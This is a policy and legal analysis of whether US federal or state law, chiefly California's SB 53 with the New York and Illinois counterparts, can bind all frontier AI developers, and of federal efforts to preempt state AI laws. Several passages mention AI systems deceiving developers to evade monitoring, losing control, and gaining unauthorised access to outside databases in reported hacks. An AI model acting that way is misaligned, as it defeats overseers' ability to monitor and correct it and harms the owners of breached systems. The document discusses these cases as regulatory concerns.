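# Whether US or California law can bind every frontier AI developer

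## The claim and the four conditions it depends on

The claim is that a single federal or California law could bind every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Statutes usually identify these models by compute, the computing power used to train them, most of which comes from specialised chips. Most frontier developers have their head offices in the United States, and most of those are in California. US export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, also make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the chips they would need to catch up. These facts are the basis for the claim that regulating a handful of American firms is enough to regulate the frontier.

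The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. Every frontier developer is within the reach of US law.
2. None of them can leave, or move out of reach the part of the business that the law is about.
3. There is a lawful rule for them to obey, federal or state.
4. Developers outside US reach are far enough behind that binding the American ones is worth what it costs.

The condition about distance is needed because Chinese companies and at least one French company also train large models, and the claim holds only if they trail American developers by a good margin. A California law has the further condition that the developers be within California's reach, and a company can leave the state without leaving the country.

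### Where the developers are

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of the American AI industry met at the White House, where six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact on AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is chiefly a chip designer, and the other five are the American companies usually described as frontier developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

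| Developer | Where it sits | Whose law reaches it at home |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | California, US |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | California, US |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Mountain View, California, with a large research staff in London | California, US; Britain for the London staff |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | California, US |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Parent company in Starbase, Texas | Texas, US |
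| Mistral | Paris | France, EU |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Hangzhou | China |
| Moonshot, ByteDance | Beijing | China |

Two of these rows changed in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI five months later, in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX, the parent, is a Texas corporation with its executive offices at Starbase, Texas (SpaceX, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). A California law that applied only to companies headquartered in the state would therefore miss one of the five developers.

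The other change was at Google DeepMind, which developed in London under a Californian parent company. In August Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of the unit. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of AI leadership from London to California. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, while the co-founder Demis Hassabis has handed over daily operations to become chair (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). Britain can still regulate what researchers do in London, but it has less power than before over the people who decide what Google trains.

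Whether the companies in the lower rows count as frontier developers depends on the definition. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced and highly talented labs pursuing the frontier, which excludes Mistral. A statute with a compute threshold might include Mistral. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics objected that a fixed threshold would cover far more than frontier models as compute grew cheaper. A later amendment added a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million. "Every frontier developer" can therefore mean a growing list of companies, some of them in countries where American officials cannot directly enforce the law.

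### What gives a government hold over a company

A government needs some leverage over a company to enforce laws against it. The most obvious source is the company's head office, which gives Texas, but not California, leverage over SpaceXAI. Staff are another source, since executives, unlike companies, can go to prison. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that anyone who shipped controlled chips or model files abroad against a presidential order would be committing a crime.

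Data centres matter because they are harder to move than a head office. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the industry's computing and, according to Redwood Research, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. A developer that moved its head office to Toronto but kept renting from these companies would still be within reach of US law. The essay acknowledges having no good estimate of where each frontier company's own compute is located, so how much leverage this gives the US is partly guesswork.

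A government has leverage over a company with customers in its territory, even if the company has no office, employee or server there. For example, a foreign drug maker has to satisfy the American regulator before it can sell to American patients. Lawyers call this kind of rule a market-access rule.

The government can apply stronger pressure through bank accounts and chip supply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Every large international bank wants to do business in the United States, so a company under such an order would struggle even to pay its staff. The government can also threaten a chip manufacturer's access to American equipment and software unless it stops supplying the company. Redwood Research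 stresses that the president can do both without asking Congress.

California can't stop a company from leaving or keep a foreign rival out. Its leverage comes from the head offices of four developers, the staff who live there, any data centres in the state, and a very large number of customers. The federal government has the same kinds of leverage nationwide, as well as leverage through banks and chips. Its strongest powers are good for keeping a company in the country or a foreign rival out. But a rule is still needed to set how developers must test their models, because freezing a developer's bank account doesn't do that.

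### Rules on building a model and rules on selling or using one

A law can regulate how a company builds a model or how the model is sold and used, and that choice determines who can escape the law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes both options as licences. Under a deployment licence, a developer can train any model but needs permission before releasing it widely, much as with medicines. Under a development licence, the developer might have to show before training begins that it has assessed the risks and can protect the finished model from theft.

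Licences that apply during development are less common, though the US government requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft and makes most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens register. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might need such licences because a model can do harm before its launch. Someone may steal it, and the company will already have used it internally and tried it out on small groups of testers. Some models may also never go on sale, only their outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. A rule about selling models would not cover that developer, although a rule about trading might.

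A rule on development reaches a company through its head office, staff and data centres, so the company can escape it by training somewhere else. A rule on sale or use applies to any company with customers in the jurisdiction. It binds Mistral and DeepSeek on the same terms as OpenAI, and a company can escape it only by giving up that market. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested such rules as a remedy for "regulatory flight", the danger that strict rules drive companies to laxer countries. They reasoned that few people will emigrate to use a different chatbot, and that companies want to serve them where they are. They pointed to the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which firms follow Californian or European rules even outside those places.

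A rule on sales does not stop anyone from training a model. It also does little about open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download, because there may be no seller to regulate after publication. Users can also remove any safeguards from a model released this way. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have often released open-weight models.

The ambitious form of the claim is about development. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of possible legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, risk assessments and audits. Most of these measures apply to work inside a lab before any customer sees a product. Congress could impose them on a company in San Francisco, but it could impose them on a company in Hangzhou only as a condition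 of selling to Americans. That condition would not constrain a company that can do without American customers, and the evaluators would still need the Chinese government's permission to enter the building.

### How chip controls keep the field small

The best AI chips come from American designers such as Nvidia and AMD, and the factories that make them, including those abroad, rely on American equipment and software. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a seller needs a licence to send a listed chip to China. Because the factories depend on American technology, the US can apply this restriction even to chips that never pass through the United States. Controls on chipmaking machines also make it harder for China to produce its own chips. According to an analysis of company roadmaps cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4% as much total processing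 power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, but it can also cite Chinese executives who name the chip shortage as their main constraint. Smugglers still move chips into China, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that US law did not prevent this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

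Cost explains why there is only one Mistral better than export controls do, since any French company can buy Nvidia's chips. A frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few firms anywhere can afford. This makes regulation easier, because a small expert staff can learn the habits of five or ten companies, and a law can leave start-ups alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their own scheme partly assumed training would stay expensive. If millions of people could build such models, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate use and prepare defences. Raw training compute seems to matter less than it did. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because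 its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. Each advance of that kind reduces the influence of chip controls on the field, even if the developers with the most chips still build the most advanced models.

### Who has argued for which part

The arguments for the four conditions come from different people with different purposes.

It is generally agreed that the developers are few and mostly American. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this to argue for regulating companies instead of models or uses, but their count covers only the United States. Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, all the leading labs are American, but only if the US government tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from using the outputs of American models to copy them.

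Redwood Research argues that companies cannot leave the United States, and so cannot credibly threaten to relocate as a way to bargain against regulation. It reasons that a company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it to escape federal control, and that the president could block enough of this to make the move fail. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export even when nobody sells them. The argument is strong on what a president could do but weaker on what a president would do, because these powers are discretionary and a White House that disliked the regulation might not mind a company leaving to avoid it. The argument also covers only departure from the United States, so it does not apply to a company moving from California to Texas.

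One condition is that a rule must exist, and despite many advocates, Washington has made little progress toward one. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, wrote in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but that is roughly what the federal government has chosen. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if developers agree to take part, Newsday reported. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke as if the companies had now accepted their responsibilities and the matter was settled. At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress for rules on all frontier companies,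 but the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

The states have gone further, with California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The administration sees this as a problem. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, lists a December 2025 order that was meant to protect companies from the cost of complying with many different state laws. The concern has some merit. Ball and Ramakrishnan show that two states could set the same compute threshold and still disagree about which models it covers, because one might count the compute used to generate synthetic training data or restart a failed run, and the other might not.

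As for developers outside US reach, Anthropic estimates that the leading American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argues for a longer lead, partly because it thinks governments in a close race will be reluctant to regulate.

Amodei comes closest to combining these arguments. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asks frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law is an obstacle. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while they do so. But the plan then calls for democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, a step he would not need if he thought American law could govern the whole frontier. None of these authors makes the full claim. It combines their separate arguments, so an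 objection to it need not be an objection to any one of them.

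## California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is the only state law on frontier AI whose main duties are already in force. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording, so they share most of its limits.

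### Whom SB 53 covers and what it requires

The law has two tiers of developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a rich parent company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

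The main duty falls on large developers, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework explains how the company looks for and reduces "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company.

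SB 53 lets each company choose its own limits on risk instead of defining how much risk is too much. The company can change those limits as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but violating the rules it has published is against the law.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. Smaller developers' reports need to cover little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This duty applies before a model goes on sale and even if it is never sold.

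A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count as critical:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
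- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. Other employees who find a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

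The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

SB 53 is mild by design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about the risks. Companies design their own precautions, and the government checks what they claim. The government's checking is the weaker part of this arrangement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points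 out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### How many companies meet the threshold

Some models probably met SB 53's threshold as early as 2025, although some commentary holds that no existing model does. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released that year, each took several times 10^26 operations to train. This is plausible because 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days, and several companies now have larger clusters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing from July, put the number of models above the threshold at a handful and cited projections of about 30 by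 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The number of companies is smaller and will grow more slowly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are very probably large frontier developers under the act. Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and easily pass the revenue test, so the total may be seven. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law applies to only a handful of actors. It also reports a worry that companies might keep a model just under 10^26 operations, or structure their business to keep revenue below $500 million.

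An exact count of covered companies is impossible because California has no public register of them and developers publish little about their training compute. Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A company can therefore be a frontier developer because of one model and release a better one that falls below the threshold and needs no transparency report. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

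### Who is within California's reach

SB 53 has no territorial clause, and its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company is based, where it trains its models or where its customers live. Read literally, it covers a company in Hangzhou that has never had a user in California. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads it more narrowly, as covering any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state. That reading is sensible, but the act contains no accessibility test.

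A court would probably require some link to California. The state's courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the Legislature clearly meant it to or the context implies that it does. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* in 2011, the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's unfair-competition law to unpaid overtime that Oracle's employees had worked in other states, even though Oracle was headquartered in California. A developer could make the same argument about a model trained and used elsewhere. The Attorney General could answer that SB 53 expressly covers development and internal use, and that the act calls for liberal interpretation.

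The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment guarantee of due process also limits state courts, which can hear a case against a company based elsewhere only if the company has enough contact with the state. Courts in a company's home state, normally where it is incorporated or has its head office, can hear any claim against it. Courts in any other state can hear a claim only if the company has deliberately done business there and the claim arises from or relates to that business.

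California should have little difficulty enforcing SB 53 against OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. Californian courts can hear any claim against them, their managers and records are in the state, and the Attorney General can collect a penalty from their assets there. Training a model in an Arizona data centre would not help either company much, because any failure to publish a framework or file a report would still happen in San Francisco.

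SpaceXAI's parent is at home in Texas, but the company sells access to its Grok models to Californians. If it released a new Grok without a transparency report, a claim over the missing report would relate directly to those sales, and a California court could very probably hear it. A model that SpaceXAI trained in Tennessee and used only internally would be a harder case, because neither the conduct nor any customer would be in California. The duty to report on internal use therefore has the weakest legal basis against companies outside the state.

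Collecting penalties could also be difficult. States must normally honour each other's court judgments, but the US Supreme Court has recognised an exception for penalties since *Huntington v. Attrill* in 1892. Nevada's highest court relied on that exception in 2011 when it refused to enforce penalties that the city of Oakland had won in a billboard dispute. Texas courts might do the same, and California would then have to collect from assets SpaceXAI holds in California. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would be in the same position, still bound by SB 53 on the models it sold in California but freer in what it did internally.

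If a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters on an American website and Californians download them, it has deployed the model under SB 53, which counts making a model available for copying as deployment. But the company may have used too little computing power in training to be a frontier developer. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its main model at the end of 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Chinese models have grown since then, but US chip controls limit their developers' computing power and may keep them below the threshold.

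A Chinese developer that did pass the threshold could still dispute a Californian court's power over it. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* in 2011, a British manufacturer had sold machines across the United States through a distributor, and one injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer. A company that posts a model online for the whole world has arguably done even less to seek out Californians. The state's case would be stronger if the company ran a chatbot and knew which subscribers were in California. In *Briskin v. Shopify* in 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states let a Californian sue a Canadian company that had tracked his phone, even though the company treated Californians like everyone else.

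China's courts have no duty to enforce a Californian penalty, so the Attorney General would again need to find assets in the state. Alibaba might have some, since its cloud business has run data centres in Silicon Valley, but a smaller lab might have none. California also can't penalise the people who adapt or host the model instead. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute in training, which excludes a start-up that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it. A federal law would make it somewhat easier to bring a foreign company to court, because a judge can often count the company's contacts with the whole country when the claim is federal. But collecting a penalty would be just as hard if the company had no assets in the United States.

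### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

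The dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. The Attorney General would have to prove what OpenAI's framework meant, and OpenAI could clarify the next version in its own favour. No suit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI and that Wiener called this a mistake. Such gaps can easily arise under the law's definitions. If an AI system breaks into a database but nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer has to report it only if the system also deceived the developer and materially raised catastrophic risk. Ziosi's report notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It recommends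 that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California officials may know more than the public record shows, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing yearly reports with anonymised figures on incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. These should at least show whether companies have been filing anything.

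### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Lawmakers then rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Both states use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
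|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Link to the state | None in the text | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No general rule; registration depends on activity in Illinois |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
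| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger and allow only the state's Attorney General to sue for these penalties.

New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly limits its reach to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as covering developers who make their models available in New York, but the wording is broader. It would cover a model that engineers in a Manhattan office helped to build, even if no New Yorker could use it. A model that SpaceXAI built and used entirely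 in Texas and Tennessee would fall outside RAISE, while SB 53's bare text would include it. RAISE's narrower reach gives a company less room to argue that New York is regulating conduct elsewhere.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, follows California in imposing its main duties without a territorial limit, and adds a registration rule much like New York's. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a statement and paid a fee. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The rule is somewhat like a licence, except that the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe. Illinois must also publish a list of the companies that file, which will give the first official count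 of large developers in at least one state.

Illinois's audit requirement is a more substantial addition. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These audits provide some of the verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing in California. Because a company's framework normally covers all its frontier models, an audit for Illinois would also produce evidence about how the company behaves in California or Texas.

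Companies have good reason to run one compliance programme for all three states. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises its clients to do so and thinks the three laws have in effect created a national standard. OpenAI endorsed SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), welcomed the three laws as progress toward a common baseline, with a federal standard to follow. OpenAI stands to benefit, since similar state laws cost less to obey than conflicting ones. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has also expressed support. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

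California, New York and Illinois can make the main American developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, as long as their laws survive the federal government's attempt to displace them. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop training a model or to meet a safety standard set by the state.

### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for regulating companies a few months before SB 53 passed. They argue in part that compute thresholds are a poorer guide to danger now that developers can train small models to reason at length. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many harmless models.

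The rest of the case for a legal test based on research spending is that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work, including how well it protects its models from theft, how it uses unreleased systems and what it does when a test goes badly. A report on a single model will miss much of that. A spending test would cover the whole company, which would know in advance that the law applied to it. Bank supervisors similarly look at the whole bank and not only at particular loans.

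One objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A compute threshold might also miss such a model, so adding a test of what a model can do would answer the objection better than returning to compute alone.

SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. The law applies to a company because of a model and imposes the heavier duties because of the company's revenue. The company then has to write a framework that covers all its frontier models and its internal use of them.

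A rule based on the company is harder for American developers to escape. Training one model abroad would not help, because the company's total research spending would still count and a subsidiary would count as an affiliate. The rule would also cover a developer that never sold its models. It would be less effective against Chinese developers. A spending test might formally cover ByteDance, but California could not audit the company's research budget.

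Californian lawmakers are now considering much stronger rules. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator had proposed "speed limits" on AI development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) analyses two bills from 7 December. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of compute that a company devotes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. One is likely to be that California would be regulating work done in other states, since SB 53 requires documents from SpaceXAI about its work in Texas and Tennessee, while a compute limit would control the work itself.

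## The federal attempt to displace state AI laws

Valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. It requires a federal statute, or a regulation from an agency that Congress has authorized to make one, so a president can't do it with an executive order alone. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to remove state AI laws through legislation and litigation, but as of early December 2026 they had not removed the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

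### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

House Republicans made the first serious attempt in 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws to that year's budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

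President Trump turned to the courts instead. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order proposed two main arguments against state laws, that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that they conflict with existing federal rules. The second argument is weak against a law like SB 53 because hardly any federal rules cover frontier AI.

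The administration still wanted a statute, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the White House opposed state regulation of AI development because it considered development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Supporters of a single national standard also argue that conflicting state rules would help China catch up.

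### The suits in California and Colorado

xAI, now SpaceXAI, brought the two best-known cases against state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used in training. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments. In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and no final judgment appears to have become public by early December.

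In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which was due to take effect at the end of June. The act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. xAI argued mainly that the act violated free speech, but also that it regulated business in other states. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law.

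The department's complaint rests on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on the interstate commerce argument from Trump's order. Colorado's act covered unintended differences in outcomes between groups, but exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that the act therefore pushed companies to take account of race and sex, and allowed some of them to discriminate. Even a complete victory on this ground would have done little to SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination.

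Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May with a milder law, SB 189, before the original took effect. This removed the law that the suit challenged, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the original act was constitutional. The administration can reasonably count this as a success, since the state gave up the law while the federal government was suing over it. But businesses had lobbied against the act since 2024 and the state had already delayed it, so the suit may be only part of the reason it was replaced.

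Neither xAI nor the Justice Department appears to have challenged SB 53 itself. xAI has complied, at least formally, by publishing a framework. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the framework barebones and says it describes xAI's precautions in general terms. A company has little reason to pay for a constitutional case against a law it can satisfy so easily.

### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

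A suit against SB 53 would probably rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not obstruct interstate trade. This limit is called "dormant" because it applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

A court first asks whether the state law discriminates against out-of-state businesses, for example by taxing only milk from other states. Such a law nearly always fails. If the law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, the challenger can still argue that its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Challengers seldom win under this test, called the *Pike* test after a 1970 case.

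Companies also used to argue that Supreme Court precedent forbade any state law whose practical effect was to regulate business in other states. They relied on several opinions from the 1980s, which said that a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders.

The Court rejected that reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers said they couldn't easily trace each cut of meat to a particular sow, so they would have to follow California's rule for pork sold anywhere in the country. All nine justices agreed that no general rule forbids a state law merely because it has large effects elsewhere. The Court read the older cases as involving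 states that tried to favor their own consumers or businesses over those in other states.

*Ross* still left two grounds for challenging a state law. A law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state may be invalid, though the Court distinguished California's ban from such a law. Courts can also still apply the *Pike* test. The producers lost under it by a single vote, and five justices thought the complaint plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges had no way to weigh that burden against the ban's moral benefits.

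The same problem is more acute for frontier models. A developer trains a model once, at enormous cost, and sells access to it everywhere. A farmer could in principle keep separate pens for pork sold in California, but nobody is going to train a separate model for the state. Opponents of state regulation therefore argue that a Californian rule on training decides what people in Texas can use, and that two states could impose incompatible requirements on the same model.

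California's defenders can reply that the pork producers made much the same argument about their supply chain and lost. SB 53 treats local and outside companies alike, and most of the developers it covers are Californian, so it is hard to call it protectionist. It also doesn't prescribe how to train a model. Its main expense is paying staff to write and follow a safety framework, which is tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million.

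California has the stronger case here for models sold in the state. Its case is weaker for models that a company trains and uses only in other states, because there may be no transaction in California. The proposed SB 27 would be even riskier because it would limit research compute. Slowing a company's research in every state is a much heavier burden than requiring a document, and a majority of the Court was willing to treat even the cost of larger pigpens as a substantial burden.

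Congress could settle the dispute either way. The dormant Commerce Clause applies because Congress has not legislated on the matter, so a statute that clearly authorised states to regulate frontier developers would remove the constitutional objection. Congress could also forbid states to regulate those developers, however local their reasons.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have replaced some state rules with federal ones. They wanted comments on the draft before introducing a bill in the House.

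Much of the federal proposal's section on frontier developers came from SB 53. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents by the same deadlines as in California. The Future of Privacy Forum noted some differences from the state laws, including that developers would have to report some incidents before anyone had been hurt, and that the definition of a reportable incident left out a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

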